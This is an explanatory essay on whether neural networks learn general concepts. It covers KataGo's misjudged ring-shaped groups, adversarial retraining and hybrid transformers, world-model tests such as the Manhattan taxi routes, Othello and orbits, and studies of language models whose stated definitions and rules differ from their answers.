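*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for transformers when they are combined with convolutional blocks in one network. The study first compared six-block designs on 9×9 boards. Against small KataGo networks, an all-transformer network won 40 percent of games and an all-convolutional one won 55 percent. The best mixture, which repeated two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, won 61 percent. The order of the blocks mattered a great deal, since a network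 that began with its transformer block won only 44 percent.

For the 19×19 board, Ju and colleagues trained a ten-block hybrid and a ten-block convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. They tested both on 24 games in which the original adversary had built a ring against KataGo. They also had each network continue play against the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 positions.

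| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in predicting the fate of ring stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the original adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct predictions of ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The improvement on ladders suggests that the hybrid is better at following long patterns in general, not only rings. Both networks learned from the same games, so the difference must come from the design.

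The remaining error is large, though. Each network predicts a point's eventual owner as a number from −1 to 1. If the correct value is 1, a confident wrong prediction of −1 has a squared error of 4, and a neutral prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1. An average of 1.07 is therefore slightly worse than predicting 0 for every ring. A network could also reach that average by being confidently wrong about roughly a quarter of the stones and right about the rest, which would fit the share of games the hybrid lost.

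Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, so the hybrid's 23.9 percent measures only its resistance to a known attack. A new attack might do much better. The vision transformer lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary but 78 percent to a retrained one, even with far more search.

The convolutional network in this study misjudged the rings badly even though it never played against itself in training, so self-play isn't necessary for the failure. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a shortage of examples remains a plausible cause of the failure both with and without self-play.

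### KataGo's transformers in 2026

In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considered the underlying research problem unsolved, because networks seem to need examples of most kinds of ring fight and will still misjudge some large rings in unusual fights.

KataGo's design changed a few months later. According to KataGo's update log, version 1.17, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which were stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The developers uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to them. On 15 September, they reported that training was going well but that training problems were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be.

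As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on ring-shaped groups. The earlier vision transformer's results are weak evidence of how they would do, because it trained for 563 processor-days without KataGo's collection of special starting positions and so learned about rings only from its own games. The new networks have had far more data and, if the main run still includes ring positions, many examples of rings. Testing them would show whether combining a better design with added examples teaches the general case, which neither has done alone.

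### Slow learning or more patches

All the retrained networks improved on rings, but none became reliable. This would happen whether they were slowly learning the general concept or accumulating corrections that each cover a few kinds of ring.

Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that a network hadn't trained on. The adversary built to beat KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5 percent of games against the final network from the nine rounds, which hadn't trained against it. KataGo's resistance to this adversary grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off. Much less carried over in the other direction. The ninth adversary, which hadn't trained against the December 2023 network, won 66 percent of games against it at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096.

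That pattern rules out the crudest kind of patch, memorising particular positions. It doesn't show that KataGo was approaching the general rule, because a correction for small square rings would also help against many similar rings. We would expect the levelling off after four rounds if the corrections applied only to a limited range of positions. But the December adversary also relied on a very specific shape, and it may have failed partly because the other network didn't play moves that helped build that shape.

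Wu's account suggests that a network could have the concept of a chain and still lose a new kind of ring fight because the fight itself is difficult. Ring fights differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring's eye and whether the group inside is alive, and some ordinary capturing races are hard even for professionals. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the defeats described here, since Tseng and colleagues found the right defence easy for an amateur in every one of these attacks, but it would matter for harder positions.

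Win rates can't show whether a network has learned the general case, because an adversary repeats whatever works. A network that misjudges half of all rings and one that misjudges a single rare kind could both lose 80 percent of their games, if the adversary can steer them into positions they misjudge often enough. The compute needed to find each new attack is a little more informative, since it should rise as the network has fewer weaknesses left. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took between 238 and 1,195 processor-days, with no clear trend. But the team stopped training at different points, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

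A more decisive experiment would use a large set of ring positions with known outcomes, varying the ring size, the shape of the group inside, the number of eyes and the presence of kos. Researchers would train a network on some combinations of these features, withhold others, and test its predictions without search as the number of combinations in training grew. If the network was learning the concept, its errors should eventually fall close to zero on all the withheld combinations, including rings larger than any in training, whereas if it was adding patches, it should improve mainly on rings similar to those in training. KataGo has supported boards of up to 50×50 since 2025, so the test could include rings too large for a standard board.

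The training examples would also need to vary. In the graph experiments, a network learned a better method when the examples too long for it to trace were removed, so a network that fails after training on one mixture of rings might succeed with another. Using adversaries to find enough varied examples takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computation.

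## Behavioural tests built from a concept's structure

An adversary can find a network's gaps, but the search takes a lot of computation and tends to settle on the first gap that wins games. Researchers who know how a concept works can write demanding tests themselves.

Testing usually starts by counting right answers on a large set of ordinary cases. This is a weak test because common cases dominate the average. By Wu's estimate, large rings are in doubt so rarely that a program could misjudge every one of them and still be right about more than 99.9 percent of natural Go games.

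A model may also get a decent average with very little knowledge. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested spatial and physical reasoning in models that accept images. The hosted models, which ran on providers' servers, answered between 41.3 and 68.9 percent of the questions correctly. After an adjustment for what a program could score by always giving the same answer, the range was 4.8 to 50.7 percent. All sixteen models had higher raw accuracy on the fifth and last kind of question than on the fourth, but only three of the hosted models still improved after the adjustment, and four did worse than the constant answer.

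### Matched variants and changed rules

A matched variant is a copy of a test case with one thing changed. The answer should change if the difference is relevant to the concept and stay the same if it isn't. Suppose each test case is paired with a variant that has the opposite correct answer. A program that always gives the same answer will get exactly one case in each pair right, so it scores 50% when cases are scored separately but zero when it must get both right to earn credit.

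Wu's edited Go positions were an informal test of this kind. KataGo failed it by changing its evaluation when only the ring had changed. It made the opposite mistake with the gift of two stones, keeping its predictions the same when Wu changed the superko rule that the trick depends on.

The superko example changes a rule but keeps the position the same. Researchers call this a counterfactual task, and *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) was an early study that used such tasks to test language models. In arithmetic, for example, 15 + 16 is 31 in base ten but 32 in base nine, because you carry at nine instead of ten. Somebody who knows how to add has to change only that step, but memorised base-ten sums won't give the answer.

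*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small language models problems whose stated rules contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on the altered ones for the model with seven billion weights, and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the model with three billion. In their written reasoning, the models went back to the familiar facts and ignored the stated rules.

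A drop like this has several possible explanations. The altered problem may be harder for anyone, as base nine is for most people, or the model may have failed to work out the new rule. *Witness* (2026) distinguishes failing to work out a rule from failing to apply it, using puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, solved 30 of 40 levels without help, 34 when the researchers added generic text to its instructions, and all 40 when they added the actual rules. The model could therefore follow unfamiliar rules once it had them, and its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering them.

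A low score is hard to interpret without a comparison of this kind. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to work out the consequences of imaginary premises in long written answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored about 65, well short of perfect. But the test had no matched questions with ordinary premises, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the false premises and how much from the difficulty of writing a complete answer.

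The *Witness* result also doesn't show that a single pass through the network applies the rule, because the model can reason in writing before it acts.

Passing matched variants is fairly weak evidence that a network has the concept, because a collection of heuristics also passes if it handles both members of every pair correctly. For example, the liberty rule based on stones and bends is right for every pair of simple open chains, however long they are. It fails on rings, but the test will reveal this only if its author thinks to include them.

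### Two routes to the same corner

A more systematic test checks whether a network's answers are all consistent with the same underlying state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised one for networks that learn to continue sequences in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They use "world model" to mean, roughly, a grasp of whatever produces the sequences, such as the street map behind a set of driving directions.

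A town has eight corners in two rows of four, with a street between every two neighbouring corners. A driver starts at the south-west corner. The directions "north, east" and "east, north" both lead to the second corner from the west in the north row, so any further sequence of directions, however long, that is possible after one route is also possible after the other.

The driver can go west, east or south from both the second and third corners of the north row, so the next turn alone can't distinguish them. A sequence of two turns can, because "east, east" is possible from the second corner, but from the third the road ends after the first "east".

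By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two sequences lead to the same state of the smallest finite automaton for a task exactly when they allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation is allowed after only one of them. That continuation may be long, so checking one step at a time can miss many of these differences.

A network that allowed every legal next move and no illegal one, in every possible state of a game, would have recovered the rules completely, but a network that is nearly always right about next moves may still be far from recovering them. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent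 of states, even though it uses no information about the board, because columns are rarely full.

Their test therefore compares longer continuations, using two kinds of pair. For compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same state:

compression = share of such pairs after which the network allows the same continuations

For distinction, they take two sequences that lead to different states. They list the shortest continuations that really separate the states, like "east, east" in the town, and those that separate them according to the network:

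recall = share of the real separating continuations that the network also treats as separating

precision = share of the network's separating continuations that really separate the states

The random Connect-4 program allows every continuation after every sequence of moves, so its recall is zero. The measures need an arbitrary threshold because a language model gives every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if each of its steps had a probability above 1 percent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with adversarial sequences, which do not need such a threshold.

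### The Manhattan taxi test

Vafa and colleagues tried the measures on a real map, using the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned each ride into an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random routes. They tested the transformers only on origin-destination pairs that had not appeared in training.

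The routes generated by all three networks suggested that they had learned the city's layout, but the other measures gave very different results. At least 96 percent of the routes were valid, and 97 percent of those from the first network were the shortest possible.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
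| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To test detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The first network's training routes averaged about 38 turns. If each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, roughly 68 percent of routes that long would have no detour, and the network completed 69 percent at that rate. So a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail, whereas a driver with a map could usually find another way to the destination.

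They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. The procedure added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. Even so, the third network's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and inserted errors at the same rate as the network's. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

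The third network is harder to assess than the other two. It told different places apart almost perfectly and handled frequent detours, but it passed the compression test only half the time. That test is strict because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair and failed the pair if the network treated even one differently. If these differences were spread evenly across pairs, a rate of 2.3 percent per continuation would be enough to produce a score of 0.50, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. Sampling only ten continuations would then have raised the score to about 0.79. But they report that the number of samples made little difference, so the network probably handles some pairs well and treats many continuations differently in others.

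When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the same network scored 100 percent on compression. The errors appear only in longer continuations, as expected from the theorem.

Results on these tests can depend heavily on the training data, as they did for two networks trained on Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks that predict moves from the list of earlier moves, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both did well on earlier tests, but the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the other scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced each move with a probability of 10 percent, the championship network produced valid games 5 percent of the time and the other network 97 percent.

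Championship players reach only a few of the legal positions, just as shortest routes cover only a few of the possible ways across Manhattan. In both experiments, the network trained on more varied sequences behaved more as if it knew the rules. But the taxi networks also differed in how much data they saw, and one was smaller, so that comparison doesn't show which difference caused the result.

Language models had similar trouble in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected the same clue after the other, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

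A compression test would be too easy if applied directly to KataGo. The program receives the whole board, so two orders of play that reach the same position produce nearly the same input. A useful version would define the state as the condition of a fight. KataGo should then give the same verdict on two capturing races with the same liberties, eyes and player to move, whether or not one of the chains forms a ring.

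### Learning something new from a few examples

The tests so far use the task a network was trained on. A concept should also help with new tasks, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this, called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend examples in one way rather than another, such as choosing between Kripke's plus and quus when both fit the same examples. The method is not a probe in the usual sense, because it never reads the network's internal activity.

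In the town with eight corners, it would work as follows. Colour each corner red or blue at random. Show the network a few routes, each labelled with the colour of the corner where it ends, and train it briefly on them. Then ask it to label other routes, and repeat the whole procedure with many new colourings. A network that thinks in corners should give two routes to the same corner the same colour every time, even when it has to guess which colour. In symbols:

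respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that answers "red" to everything gets a perfect result on the first measure and the worst possible result on the second, so both are needed. For their experiments, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the two measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess.

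#### Orbits without gravitation

Their best-known experiment uses planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the planets. Its predictions were very accurate. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

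They then trained copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The answers in these examples depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When generalising from the examples, the copies often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

In a more direct test, they trained it to predict forces in our own solar system. They gave it 1 percent of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities,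 so the search was able to find the law.

#### Boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs on Othello. One was a transformer. The other four, an RNN, an LSTM and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2, read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. After learning to predict moves, all five nearly always chose a legal one.

| Design | Top move is legal | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards |
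|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The games in this test all consisted of the same opening moves in different orders. Otherwise, a network could have scored well by noticing that two games contained the same moves, without working out the board position.

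A transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. By this standard, learning the game had not given the trained transformer any tendency to work in terms of boards. But other results in the study show that training had taught it something about the board that it could reuse. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent.

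The scores also depend on how many examples the network gets. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the board and 0.36 for distinguishing boards. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The balance between the two scores therefore partly reflects the test's settings and isn't a fixed property of the network.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move can treat those boards alike. All five networks were worse at distinguishing boards that shared the same legal moves than boards that did not. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. A Mamba network trained to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

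This coarser state can be enough for good predictions. A transformer can use all the earlier moves each time it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to keep a complete representation of the board between moves. Such a network might identify the legal moves exactly without having a single representation of the board. Its poor result would then show that the researchers had tested it for a concept it didn't need.

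### Replies to the orbit experiment

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the extra training can destroy what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they retrained the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

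They attribute this to the retraining data, which contained only one value for the mass of the star. The network could use shortcuts to reduce its error on such narrow data, and it lost much of its information about speed and distance as a result. This explanation fits the test on our solar system well, but it fits the five odd formulas less well because the systems behind them had stars of many masses.

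A careless tester can also make the opposite error, mistaking what a network learns during the test for what it already knew. In a simulation of supernova explosions, none of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested had learned to predict the explosion well, and the fixed formula correctly found almost no sign of the energy the researchers were looking for. After full retraining, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the retraining had taught the network something new.

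A correlation of 0.91 is still some way from an exact law. The linear formula's predictions were wrong by about 25 percent on average, and the equation that Internò and colleagues recovered from them contained the inverse square of the distance plus a leftover term. The two studies also measure different things. The fixed formula shows that the network contains information about force, but a network could contain that information without relying on it when it learns a new task. The retraining shows whether the network does rely on it.

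Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough ordering of the bins, which makes it hard to calculate distances accurately.

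They gave new transformers plain numbers for simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed sun. With this change, and some noise added in training to keep errors from building up, the networks predicted orbits well. Which law they learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

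and the acceleration comes from the force. A network that saw two positions represented the force almost perfectly, with a linear formula accounting for 99.9 percent of its variation. A network that saw 100 positions represented the force less well, at about 90 percent, but it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

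The second network had learned the ellipse, which is a correct general description of a single planet's orbit, rather than Newton's law or a patchwork of partial approximations. A test only for forces would have counted this as a failure.

### What counts as a world model

Part of this disagreement is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study defines recovery of a world model by behaviour, so that a network succeeds if it allows all the valid sequences and no others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define it by what happens inside. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f the part of the network up to some internal layer. That layer contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

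g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function φ reduces the world to a short description, such as a position on a floor plan, and g reads the same description from the network's internal activity. Both have to be simple, since a complicated enough g could compute the description itself.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function can read the description directly from the input. Small liberty counts in KataGo fail this condition because hand-written code puts them in the input. A world model is emergent only if no equally simple function can read the description from the output. KataGo has to predict who will own each point, so finding that information in its last layers would be unsurprising. A world model is causal if changing the description changes some aspect of the output as predicted. It can also be local, meaning it works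 only in some part of the world.

A system can behave perfectly without meeting this definition. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. Nobody would say that this program contains a model of the game. Conversely, the orbit network might satisfy the equation for forces and still generalise poorly from new examples.

In real networks, the equation holds only approximately, and Li and colleagues point out that this allows a network to mix a world model with other procedures. If g read the correct state of every group in 99.9 percent of Go positions, the fit would normally count as excellent, but the remaining 0.1 percent could all be positions with large rings, on which the network used some other procedure. A network could also apply a general model and heuristics to the same position and combine their results. Li and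 colleagues therefore treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour.

### What black-box tests can refute

Black-box tests use only a network's inputs and outputs. They are good at refuting claims of exactness, because one confirmed error on a ring is enough. Consistency tests also don't need an answer key. If a network gives opposite verdicts on two positions that contain the same fight, the researcher knows, without solving the fight, that at least one verdict is wrong. This makes many more positions usable as tests in Go, where nobody can solve every life-and-death problem.

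A refutation applies only to the concept being tested. The orbit experiment counts against the claim that the network extends new examples by Newton's law, but not against its having had some other general method. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, observes that researchers have no agreed standard for testing world models and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. In the Othello results, for example, the same transformer appeared to ignore the board on one measure and to make good use of it on another.

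Passing tests can only limit how often a network fails. If it passes n cases drawn at random, the usual rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate on such cases is below about 3/n. Passing 1,000 ordinary Go games would limit the rate to 0.3 percent, but large rings are rare enough that the network could fail on every one and stay below that limit. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 games. Drawing the 3,000 cases from ring positions would be far more informative, but would still provide little evidence about a kind of ring missing from the sample. The limit also doesn't apply to play against an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose its positions at random.

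These tests also cannot identify the procedure behind correct answers. The Othello network trained on artificial games scored at least 0.98 on compression and on both distinction measures, about as high as any network has scored. Yet Li and colleagues cite studies of the internals of networks of this kind that found brittle heuristics alongside a model of the board.

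## Comparing what a model states with what it does

KataGo outputs only moves, win estimates and ownership predictions, so researchers must infer its rule for chains from these outputs. A language model can also define a liberty, explain an answer in writing and write a program that counts liberties, so researchers can also compare the rule it states with the answers it gives.

### When a correct definition is good evidence

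Someone who can define a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, can usually recognise one too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether we can assume the same of a language model. They argue that short exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

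In their formal version, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the concept. The same holds for language models only if they misinterpret concepts in the same ways as people. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone correctly but misinterprets the concept.

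Suppose beginners at Go make only two mistakes when counting liberties, which are counting shared points twice and counting diagonal points. For an L-shaped chain of three stones, these mistakes give 8 and 12, and the right answer is 7. That question would then be a keystone for beginners, because only those who count correctly would answer 7. But a network might use a rule that a beginner probably wouldn't, "twice the stones, plus two, minus the bends", which also gives 7 here but fails on rings.

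### Right definitions and wrong examples

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined every concept. It then had to classify examples, produce new ones that met set conditions, and edit existing ones, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The researchers, a program or hired behavioural scientists graded the models' examples, depending on the subject.

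The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The first three columns below give the share of answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. The published classification and incoherence scores are twice the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The table lists half of each of these scores.

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Rejects its own example |
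|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then had to complete a poem in that scheme. It put "soft" where the line had to rhyme with "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

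Giving a correct definition might be too easy a test of whether a model has a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on later questions.

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument depends on how people misunderstand concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues offer mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but selected examples cannot replace giving people the same questions. The results show that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do, but not how much better a guide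 it is for people.

The post also says that doubling the scores makes them look worse, and it halves all three columns to correct for this. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification scores, so the post makes the failures at producing and editing look half as common as they were.

### One wrong concept or several

A model that misapplies a concept may have a single wrong version of it, or several versions that conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was an example. The last column of the table shows how often the two responses disagreed.

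They conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases, but it fits DeepSeek-R1 much less well. R1 failed about half of the editing tasks but contradicted itself only 2 percent of the time, which looks more like a consistent mistake or a specific difficulty with editing. The models also chose their own examples, so a model could have scored well by picking easy ones.

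A second measure starts from exam questions that a model has answered correctly. For each one, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its answers. It also grades answers that it has deliberately made slightly wrong. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one in 31 percent of cases. Each mismatch means the model made a mistake, though not always in the answer. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then failed to agree with that answer. The measure misses cases where the model gets both the answer and the grade wrong, so 31 percent is a lower bound on the share of cases with a mistake. The published figure of 0.62 is twice that, so it is not a lower bound on how often the models go wrong.

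*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) turns this idea into a set of tests. A model identifies the concept behind a benchmark question, produces something that relies on it, and then evaluates the result under a related prompt. The score is how often the evaluation agrees with what the model produced. It measures consistency rather than correctness, since a model that applied the same wrong rule both times would score perfectly.

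Nobody appears to have repeated the original Potemkin tests with 2026 models. The seven models in the table are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Rules that are better or worse than the answers

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each one. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a simple idea, such as "inside" or "above", which the solver has to apply to a new grid. When the grids came as text, the best models gave about as many right answers as people did, but their rules relied on incidental features of the grids more often than people's rules did. When the grids came as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

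So accuracy alone overrated the models on text and underrated them on images. But an unintended rule isn't necessarily wrong. Two rules can fit all the examples, as Kripke's plus and quus do, and only the puzzle's designer knows which one was meant.

The closest test of 2026 models uses invented physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, not mass times acceleration. The models received twelve everyday observations from this world, such as a block that moves at full speed the instant somebody starts to pull it, but were never shown the law itself. Each model stated the rules behind the observations, rewrote them in a form that others could apply, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session and passed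 on only its final text. Each model went through the process five times.

| Model | Passed on stating the rules | Passed on rewriting them | Passed on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

This is nearly the reverse of the Potemkin pattern. When stating the rules, Gemini usually gave the real law, but its predictions were nearly always correct under the invented one. Claude twice omitted or distorted a rule while rewriting it and still predicted correctly. Failing to state a rule correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use it, especially since Zhang also marked statements as failures if they contained a forbidden word, such as "velocity".

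The models did worse in a second invented world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second. They almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size using real physics. None of the 15 runs passed every stage. The models' reviews of their own work didn't help much either. In each of the three worlds Zhang tested, when a run contained a mistake, the review reported no mistake at least two-thirds of the time.

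A model can also write down the right answer and not choose it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of questions about cancer treatment, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision was different. The scoring program only checked whether the step appeared in the text. Reasoning that lists several options will often mention the right one by chance, so the share of questions where a model knew the correct step but chose another may be smaller.

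### Language models on life-and-death problems

Go allows a stricter comparison because its rules determine which answers are right. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 600 life-and-death problems, where the player must find the first move that saves or kills a group. In one version the model chose from four moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself. KataGo, a Go engine, searched each problem with 200 visits.

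| System | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31% | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

On the hard problems, the three language models recognised the right move only slightly more often than the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Gemini beat KataGo on the easy open problems, but that may be weak evidence of how well KataGo reads a fight, because KataGo looks for the best move on the whole board, which can be outside the fight.

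Bai and colleagues also tested whether the models chose the corresponding move after changes to the board that leave the problem the same. The models did so only 60 percent of the time when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, 64 percent when it was mirrored, and 78 percent when the colours were swapped. The test used only ten problems per model and asked for a single-letter answer, so it shows little about what the models do when they reason at length.

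In longer answers, the models sometimes made mistakes about liberties, captures or coordinates partway through a sequence of moves. More often they never seriously analyzed the right first move, or accepted a line of play that the opponent could refute. These are mostly failures of search, and a person who knows exactly what a liberty is can fail in the same ways. Bai and colleagues did not test ring-shaped groups separately.

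### Good moves with wrong explanations

A language model plays far better Go after training on expert data. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LoGos on ten million positions analysed by the Go program KataGo, 100,000 human commentaries, and written reasoning about mathematics and programming. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly. LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6 percent of test positions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested, did so in 34.3 percent. The test is lenient, since a network that imitates beginners scored 67.4 percent, but LoGos also scored slightly higher than a network that imitates top amateurs and professionals, which reached 87.8 percent.

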